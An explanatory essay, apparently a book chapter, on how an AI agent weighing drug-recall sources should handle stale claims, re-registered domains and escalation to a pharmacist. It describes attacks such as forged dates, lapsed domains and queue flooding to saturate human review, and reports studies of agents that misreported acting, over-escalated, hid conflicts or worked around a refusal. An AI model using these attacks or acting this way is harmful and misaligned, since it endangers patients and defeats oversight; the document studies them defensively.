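The system's results on real data are mixed. On 897 questions about news, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that Google has since replaced several times, was right 45.0% of the time when it received the most similar passages. Favouring recent passages lowered this to 38.1%; the newest passage is often the wrong one for a question about the past. Favouring passages close to the date the question was about raised accuracy to 48.8% when the researchers supplied that date, but only to 45.9% when software had to work it out from the question.

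The cut-off did poorly in the main test. It flagged 84 (24.6%) of the 341 answers that were wrong despite the model's high confidence. But it flagged 29.4% of all answers, so a random selection of the same size would have caught more of the confident mistakes. Syed and colleagues point out that the benchmark supplied only relevant passages, which left little difference in age for the rule to use. A strict cut-off helped in another test, where the system had the correct dates but ranked passages by similarity alone. The system retrieved the right evidence for 46.9% of the questions that passed the cut-off, compared with 34.1% of all questions, but only about a third of all questions passed.

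Syed and colleagues also looked for the best decay rates in the records of 100 real hospital patients. The best rate for diagnoses was zero, which supports Karhade's argument for separate lifetimes. Laboratory results needed the fastest decay. The best rate for vital signs was almost zero, although Syed and colleagues use them elsewhere as an example of fast decay. Even experts' guesses about lifetimes therefore need testing.

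### Names that change owners

None of these rules detects when a name has changed owners. If the owner of a web address stops renewing its registration, somebody else can register it. In *Domain-Z*, Lever, Walls and colleagues call the trust that the new owner inherits "residual trust" and found that attackers exploit it.

Such changes are common. Infoblox, which sells protection against harmful addresses, counted more than 50,000 registrations a day in the first half of 2026 of addresses that a previous owner had let lapse, under general endings such as .com. These made up nearly a fifth of all new registrations under those endings. Many of the buyers may have no bad intentions, but an address with ten years of history can look established to software that judges it by age.

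*Domains Do Change Their Spots* (Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022) notes that automated processes such as system updates, like people, keep trusting lapsed addresses. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes an analytics service that closed in 2014. Years later, online shops still had its code on their pages, and criminals who registered its old address used it to steal card details from customers of more than 40 shops.

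A domain name can also control things besides its website. *The Abandoned Side of the Internet* (2014) found 214 lapsed domain names in the records of the European internet registry through which an attacker could have taken over 773 blocks of 256 internet addresses. About 90% of the resources at risk were still in use. The same weakness exists in the Ethereum Name Service, which lets people send cryptocurrency to a readable name instead of a long code. *Ethereum Name Service* (2021) counted 16,017 expired names that still had payment addresses or other records attached to them or their subdomains. Some wallets continued to use such records, so a payment could go to whoever had registered the name most recently.

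A web certificate doesn't show that a domain has changed owners. According to Dark Reading's *Are You Prepared for a Zombie (Domain) Apocalypse?*, a browser may also give the new owner the old owner's permissions, such as access to a visitor's camera.

Suppose the trade news site closes, its domain lapses and an attacker registers it. The agent finds the right domain, a valid certificate and a report dated today, so it applies the old reliability of 0.70. Claim decay doesn't lower that figure because the report is new, and a reputation score that gives old evidence less weight responds only after the agent has recognised some false reports.

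The agent can instead compare dates. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* proposes blocking code from any address registered after a chosen date, and suggests the rule could be adapted to spot addresses that had expired and been registered again. For the pharmacy, the agent can compare the registration date with its own records. If the records go back to 2019 and the current registration began last month, most of that history belongs to somebody else, and the site should start again at 0.50. This doesn't catch every change of owner, since a company can sell an address without letting the registration lapse.

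### What decay gives an attacker

Trust decay favours the most recent publisher, and an attacker can publish every day. With a 30-day half-life, a genuine listing from the regulator counts for less after 35 days than a fresh report from the trade site. Grofsky's ranking rule has the same bias. A page published today with a similarity of 0.50 scores 0.65, just ahead of an eight-week-old page with a similarity of 0.90.

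The danger is greatest for settled facts, because nobody has a reason to publish them again. Suppose the manufacturer, the wholesaler and the trade site all report the recall on the same day and never mention it again. The doubtful regulator's page continues to list the lot as safe, and whoever runs it updates the date every morning. If the agent applies a 30-day half-life to everything, the probability of a recall falls from 0.955 on the first day to 0.62 after 30 days, and drops below one half on day 43. An attacker can therefore get the agent to dispense a lot that is still under recall by waiting and keeping the page's date current.

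When a later observation repeats a value, Karhade's system treats the fact as confirmed and resets its age. But an attacker can repeat a false claim just as easily, and a wholesaler that automatically re-exports last month's list hasn't checked anything. A new date should renew a claim only if the source has checked the claim again.

An attacker can also change the date, which on a web page is just more text. In the United Airlines case, decay would have given no protection because the date was wrong. The bankruptcy article was 2,099 days old on 8 September 2008, so with a 30-day half-life its weight should have been practically zero. With the date that Google found on the page, it was one day old and would have kept about 98% of its weight. An agent that prefers fresh news would have ranked it near the top.

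The agent's own record of when it first saw a page is harder to manipulate than the date on the page. The agent can use this record to detect a site that claims a long history it doesn't have. It can also detect an old text republished with a new date, if it has seen that text before. It wouldn't have caught the United article this way unless it had a copy from 2002, since Google's software was also seeing the link for the first time. A signature that covers the date proves the source wrote that date, but not that the source checked its facts that day.

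### Asking again, and taking a claim back

Decay lowers the agent's probability to 0.907 without giving it any new information. Asking the source again can settle whether it still stands by its claim. If the wholesaler confirms the recall, its factor returns to 4 and the probability to 0.955. If its feed now lists the lot as safe, the factor of 4 counts the other way, the odds become 21 to 16, and the probability falls to 0.57.

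A new request takes time and sometimes costs money, so the agent shouldn't repeat every lookup. It should ask again when the old claim could change the decision. In this case it would pull the lot after either answer, so it doesn't need to ask. The agent can still use the age of claims to decide which to check first, much as Chronofy's cut-off leads to a request for new data. But asking again fails if an attacker controls the channel, because the same false claim will come back with today's date.

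Explicit withdrawal relies on the source to announce that an earlier claim no longer holds. It can take effect at once, and it doesn't lower trust in permanent facts. The agent has to be sure who is withdrawing the claim. A forged notice that a recall has ended would do more damage than another page listing the lot as safe, because it could remove the manufacturer's factor of 9 rather than just compete with it. Karhade's system replaces a value when a sufficiently different one appears later, so a pharmacy using it would have to accept replacements only from the original source or one with authority on the subject.

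A withdrawal also has to reach everyone who acted on the claim. The expired Ethereum names remained dangerous partly because their records stayed in place after the registrations ended. In the recall example, the manufacturer might correct its bulletin while the wholesaler and the trade site still show the version they copied.

Even a prompt, widely read correction may not undo all the damage. Bloomberg corrected the United story 36 minutes after the summary arrived. Carvalho and colleagues used the wider stock market, other airlines and the price of oil to estimate what the shares would have been worth without the false news. The shares were still clearly below that estimate after three trading sessions and did not reach it until the seventh day. The economists tested several explanations, including that month's banking crisis, and found no evidence for any of them. An agent that stores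 its claims separately can do better, because it can delete the withdrawn claim and recalculate the odds from the rest.

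## Handing the decision to a person

When the agent calculates a probability that is too uncertain to act on, it can escalate, which means handing the decision to a person. A pharmacist who phones the manufacturer may settle in a few minutes what the agent can't settle from web pages. But the pharmacist's time costs money, and an agent that asks about every lot doesn't save any work.

### When a review is worth its cost

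DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for when to ask. If the agent escalates, a person has to spend time on the case, which costs c. If the agent acts and is wrong, the error costs a larger amount, L. Acting correctly costs nothing. An agent that is right with probability p therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p)L when it acts, and it should ask when

c < (1 − p)L, or p < 1 − c/L.

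Suppose a review costs the pharmacy 20 and a wrong decision about a lot costs 400. The threshold for acting without a review is then 1 − 20/400 = 0.95. Once the agent allows for doubt about the regulator's page, the probability of a recall is 0.955. Acting has an expected cost of 18, which is less than the cost of a review, so the agent acts. When the wholesaler's entry has aged 30 days, the probability is 0.907 and acting has an expected cost of about 37, so the agent asks a person.

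Only the ratio of the two costs matters. An operator who can't put a price on an error may still be able to say how many reviews they would pay for to prevent one. In this example, the number is 20.

The rule works only if p is accurate. Suppose the trade site repeated the manufacturer's bulletin and the agent doesn't notice. The agent still calculates 0.955 and acts. The correct figure is 0.90, at which acting has an expected cost of 40, twice the price of a review. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proves that the extra cost of such mistakes depends on how well the agent's probabilities match its actual success rate, and concludes that improving those probabilities matters more than refining the rule for when to ask.

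DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also assume that the reviewer is always right. In Shaikh's version the reviewer is right with probability q, so the expected loss from asking is c + (1 − q)L and the threshold becomes q − c/L. Shaikh's reviewer is a stronger language model, but the algebra is the same for a person. The threshold falls to 0.93 with a pharmacist who is right 98% of the time, and to 0.90 with one who is right 95% of the time. In the second case the agent, at 0.907, should act without asking.

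The relevant accuracy is the pharmacist's on the cases the agent sends, which are probably harder than average. A reviewer who approves whatever the agent proposes is right only as often as the agent, so the pharmacy gains no accuracy for the 20 it pays.

### When one error costs more than the other

Using 400 for every error treats two different mistakes as equal. Dispensing a recalled lot may injure a patient, while withholding a good one may only mean ordering a replacement. Suppose withholding a good lot counts as a loss of 40 instead. At 0.907, the expected loss from withholding is 0.093 × 40, or about 3.7, well below the 20 for a review, so the agent should pull the lot without asking anyone.

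Each action now needs its own threshold. Withholding has a lower expected loss than a review if the probability of a recall exceeds 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. Dispensing has a lower expected loss than a review if the probability that the lot is safe exceeds 1 − 20/400 = 0.95. The agent should therefore ask for a review only when the probability of a recall is between 0.05 and 0.5.

| Probability of a recall | Expected cost of withholding | Expected cost of dispensing | Cost of a review | Cheapest choice |
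|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.955 | 1.8 | 382 | 20 | Withhold |
| 0.907 | 3.7 | 363 | 20 | Withhold |
| 0.41 | 23.6 | 164 | 20 | Ask |
| 0.32 | 27.2 | 128 | 20 | Ask |
| 0.03 | 38.8 | 12 | 20 | Dispense |

This also makes invented sources less useful to an attacker. The four unknown trade sites that lowered the probability of a recall to 0.41 would no longer get the lot dispensed. With these costs, they would only trigger a review, and the attacker would need eight such sites to push the probability below 0.05.

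If a patient depends on a drug that has no substitute, however, withholding a good lot could also cause a loss of 400, and the agent should then ask a person whenever the probability of a recall is between 0.05 and 0.95.

### The thresholds models use on their own

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured how eight language models decide when to escalate when nobody gives them a threshold. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The correct answers came from records of real human decisions. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

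To control how confident a model ought to be, the researchers included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in the prompt. In one prompt, for example, they told the model that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. They then fitted a line to each model's escalation rates at different accuracies. They took the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time as its implicit threshold.

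| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5 nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. At the other extreme, GPT-5 mini would usually act when it had a 60% chance of being right. With the pharmacy's original costs, acting at 60% has an expected cost of 160, compared with 20 for asking. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5 mini was less cautious than the smaller GPT-5 nano. Newer models have since replaced most of the eight.

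The researchers then removed the accuracy figure from the prompt to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often as it had with a stated accuracy of 90%, they inferred a self-estimate of 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

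On average, GPT-5 mini's estimate of its own accuracy (80%) was close to the actual figure (78%), but it underestimated itself by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments. These estimates are indirect, and several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose, so the same rate could correspond to more than one level of confidence.

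A model's confidence in its own accuracy was also largely independent of how readily it escalated, so an operator has to measure both. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy but was still one of the two models that escalated most readily.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to correct two models' thresholds. They told both models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice.

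| Prompt | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen because its predictions improved but it also escalated less. Qwen needed both to be told the costs and to have time to reason about them.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, calculating the expected cost of an error and comparing it with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly 98.3% to 100% of the time, even on the film task, which was not in its training data.

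Without the accuracy figure, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. When an error cost four times as much as a review, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to judge its own accuracy. Ordinary software can apply the rule without training, so the pharmacy's operator would do better to have code calculate the odds and compare them with the threshold.

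### Noticing a conflict and carrying on

Whoever applies the threshold, the agent first has to recognise that its sources disagree, and then stop. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair the agent should go ahead, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask for clarification. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a document. In the changed task, the file is still marked 2024, but the official registry lists 2025 as the approved version.

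An agent got credit for a pair only if it handled both versions correctly, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories. The 17 models averaged 28% on it, compared with 67% when the agent lacked a tool it needed. On conflicting evidence, Claude Opus 4.7 did best at 40%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 36.7%, while GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%. Each category had only 30 to 39 pairs and each model tried them once, so small differences between models mean little. Anthropic has since released newer Opus models.

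The agents often had the information they needed. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool had returned the result that should have stopped the agent. Looking up more sources would probably not have helped these agents.

Some agents raised the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it acted and then told the user it hadn't. In another 17.8%, it took no action but didn't clearly refuse or ask for help, which in the pharmacy could leave a lot on hold without anyone knowing why. The models were no more careful when a mistake would change something, such as a booking or a bank balance, than when it would only produce a wrong report.

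Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, looked at what agents tell the user after a conflict. They tested five combinations of model and agent software. Some tasks supplied two passages that contradicted each other, while others required long web searches on questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly from memory. In the four combinations they could test with contradictory passages, accuracy was between 3.0% and 6.5%, compared with 39% to 65% when the passages agreed.

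The researchers had another model check whether the agent noticed the conflict during its work and whether its final answer mentioned any remaining uncertainty. They counted these mentions only in wrong answers. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was good at noticing conflicts, scoring 90% on one set of web searches, but its wrong answers often didn't mention them. Across agents and tasks, the estimated share of wrong answers that mentioned uncertainty fell from about 38% where accuracy was low to under 10% where it was high. A user who has learned to rely on an accurate agent may therefore get less warning when it is wrong.

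The conflicting answers usually first appeared in the first tenth of the agent's work, so the agent often had time to follow up. Sun and colleagues added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On one set of questions, this raised the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that admitted uncertainty from 1.6% to 60.7%, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Claude Code's share rose from 13.9% to 60.8%.

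The measure leaves out correct answers, so an agent's score would improve just as much if it started adding a caveat to every answer. If the pharmacy agent did that, its pharmacist would soon learn to ignore the caveats.

Sun and colleagues recommend building a separate escalation step into the agent's software so that a conflict found early can't be left out of the final answer, but they didn't test this. The pharmacy could add this step by storing each source's claim about a drug lot in its own data field. Code could then compare the fields and block dispensing if the probability of a recall was between 0.05 and 0.5, even if the model's summary omitted the conflict.

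### A queue that an attacker can fill

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and a pharmacist takes six minutes to review each one it escalates. If it escalates 5%, the 50 reviews take five hours, which one pharmacist can manage in a shift. If it escalates 30%, the 300 reviews take 30 hours, which would fill the shifts of almost four pharmacists.

An attacker can cause this increase on purpose. When all four genuine sources list a lot as safe, the odds against a recall are 1,596 to 1. If six invented trade sites report a recall and the agent gives each a reliability of 0.70, the probability of a recall rises to about 0.09, which is high enough to require a review. If the same six sites name 250 lots that the agent would otherwise have dispensed that day, they add 25 hours of work, even though the agent still rates a recall as unlikely for each lot. Disputes that matter then have to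 wait in the same queue.

Sorting the queue by how much each review is likely to save wouldn't help, because the attacker's disputes would go to the front. At their probability of 0.09, withholding and dispensing have almost the same expected cost, so a review saves the most.

Grouping disputes by the sources that caused them would help more. All 250 disputes depend on whether six unfamiliar sites are genuine, which a pharmacist may be able to settle in a few minutes. Giving unfamiliar sites a reliability of 0.50 would prevent these disputes.

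Long queues may also make reviewers less careful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests and then gets steadily worse. Dangerous actions got through more often when the agent escalated everything than when it escalated about two-thirds of its actions. An attacker could also get a malicious action approved by burying it among harmless ones. Both results follow from an assumption about fatigue, which Turan didn't fit to measurements of real people.

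*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly goes wrong. The pharmacy should therefore limit the queue before a mistake happens. It could track how many cases are waiting and how long the pharmacist spends on each, and treat a sudden rise in disputes as a possible attack.

### Approving by habit

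People may approve requests without reading them even when they have time. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because many of them ask for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approved requests without reading them.

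Anthropic reports an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, which now replaces most approval requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to promote the automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who handled more than 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start.

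The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting a task, so they don't approve everything. This doesn't mean that they are better at spotting danger in plans, since people can reject a plan simply because they want something else. But a person who sees a few substantial questions may well pay more attention than one who sees hundreds of small ones.

The content of the request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In 80 of these, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it may allow any code in that file to run.

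People can approve fewer of an agent's actions by hand and still oversee it well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. Similarly, a pharmacist could check a few of an agent's routine decisions at random instead of approving each one.

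*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists further remedies, including moving people between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and flagging approvals that look careless. It also recommends choosing reviewers with the expertise to judge the agent's output. For the pharmacy, this would mean sending recall disputes to someone who knows how recalls work, even if another employee is free sooner.

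### What the reviewer needs to see

A message that reads "Lot 114 is probably under recall. Withhold it?" invites the pharmacist to agree. The agent could instead send the evidence behind the 0.907 in a form like this:

| Source | Claim about lot 114 | What the agent knows about the origin | Date of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page that looks like the regulator's | Safe | Not verified | Today, according to the page |
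| Manufacturer's bulletin | Recalled | Published by the manufacturer | Today |
| Wholesaler's feed | Recalled | Received through the usual feed | 30 days ago |
| Trade news site | Recalled | No sign that it copied another source | Today |

The pharmacist can now see that the only source against a recall is the one the agent couldn't verify. Code should fill in the last two columns from stored data, so that they can't get lost in a summary. The original pages should be one click away, in case the agent has misread a lot number.

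Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure?*, a study of 303 people working with compromised agents, that reviewers can be misled too. The pharmacist therefore needs a way to check the claims without relying on the agent's account of them. The pharmacy can keep the regulator's and the manufacturer's telephone numbers in its own records. A number that the agent has just found online isn't good enough, because it may be false, as the airline numbers were.

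The check also has to be easy. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and take little effort to verify. If calling the manufacturer means searching for a number and waiting an hour, a pharmacist with 50 reviews to finish may skip the call and accept the agent's conclusion.

Another useful item is whether the pharmacy can undo the decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give agents permission, suggests showing this in the request and requiring extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. The pharmacy can return a held lot to the shelf, but it can't undo a dose a patient has already taken.

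The reviewer's answer also has to bind the agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit. If a pharmacist decides to withhold a batch of medicine, software should block every way of dispensing it, and the agent shouldn't be able to ask another pharmacist the same question until it has new evidence.

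### When nobody answers

An escalation can arrive at night or when the queue is already full. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a draft standard for how agents and people handle shared work. It lets an agent ask a narrow question with a fixed set of answers, a deadline, and a default that applies if nobody answers in time. It also lets one person hand unfinished work to another, for example at the end of a shift.

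The draft treats a decision not to answer differently from silence. A pharmacist might decline to decide because the evidence is too weak, or might never have seen the message. If the system records both as "no answer", the agent can't tell whether to look for better evidence or find another person. When a reviewer changes the agent's proposal, Shahid and colleagues also want the system to record the change and the reason, so that the operator can later look for patterns.

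The operator still has to choose the default, and the costs already in use can guide the choice. Without a reviewer, the agent can only withhold or dispense. Withholding has a lower expected cost if

40(1 − P) < 400P, or P > 1/11,

where P is the probability of a recall. For almost the whole range in which the agent asks for help, from 0.05 to 0.5, it should therefore withhold the lot if nobody answers. Between 0.05 and about 0.09, dispensing has the lower expected cost. An operator could reasonably withhold the lot there too, because the probabilities aren't accurate enough to justify such a fine distinction.

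The default also determines what an attacker gains by filling the queue. If the agent dispenses the drug when no one answers, an attacker can raise hundreds of disputes and wait for the deadline to pass on the one lot they want dispensed. If the agent withholds the drug instead, the same attack keeps good medicine off the shelves. Withholding 250 good lots would cost the pharmacy 10,000, twice the cost of reviewing them all.

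The agent should put the lot on hold before it sends the question, so that no one dispenses the lot while the pharmacist decides. But a hold can do more harm the longer it lasts. If withholding a good lot does 40 units of harm a day and dispensing a recalled one does 400, withholding a good lot for ten days does as much harm as dispensing a recalled one. If the pharmacist misses the deadline, the agent should therefore send the question to a second person and keep the lot on hold in the meantime. For drugs that patients can't safely go without, the operator needs to decide in advance how long the hold may last and whom the agent should call when it ends.
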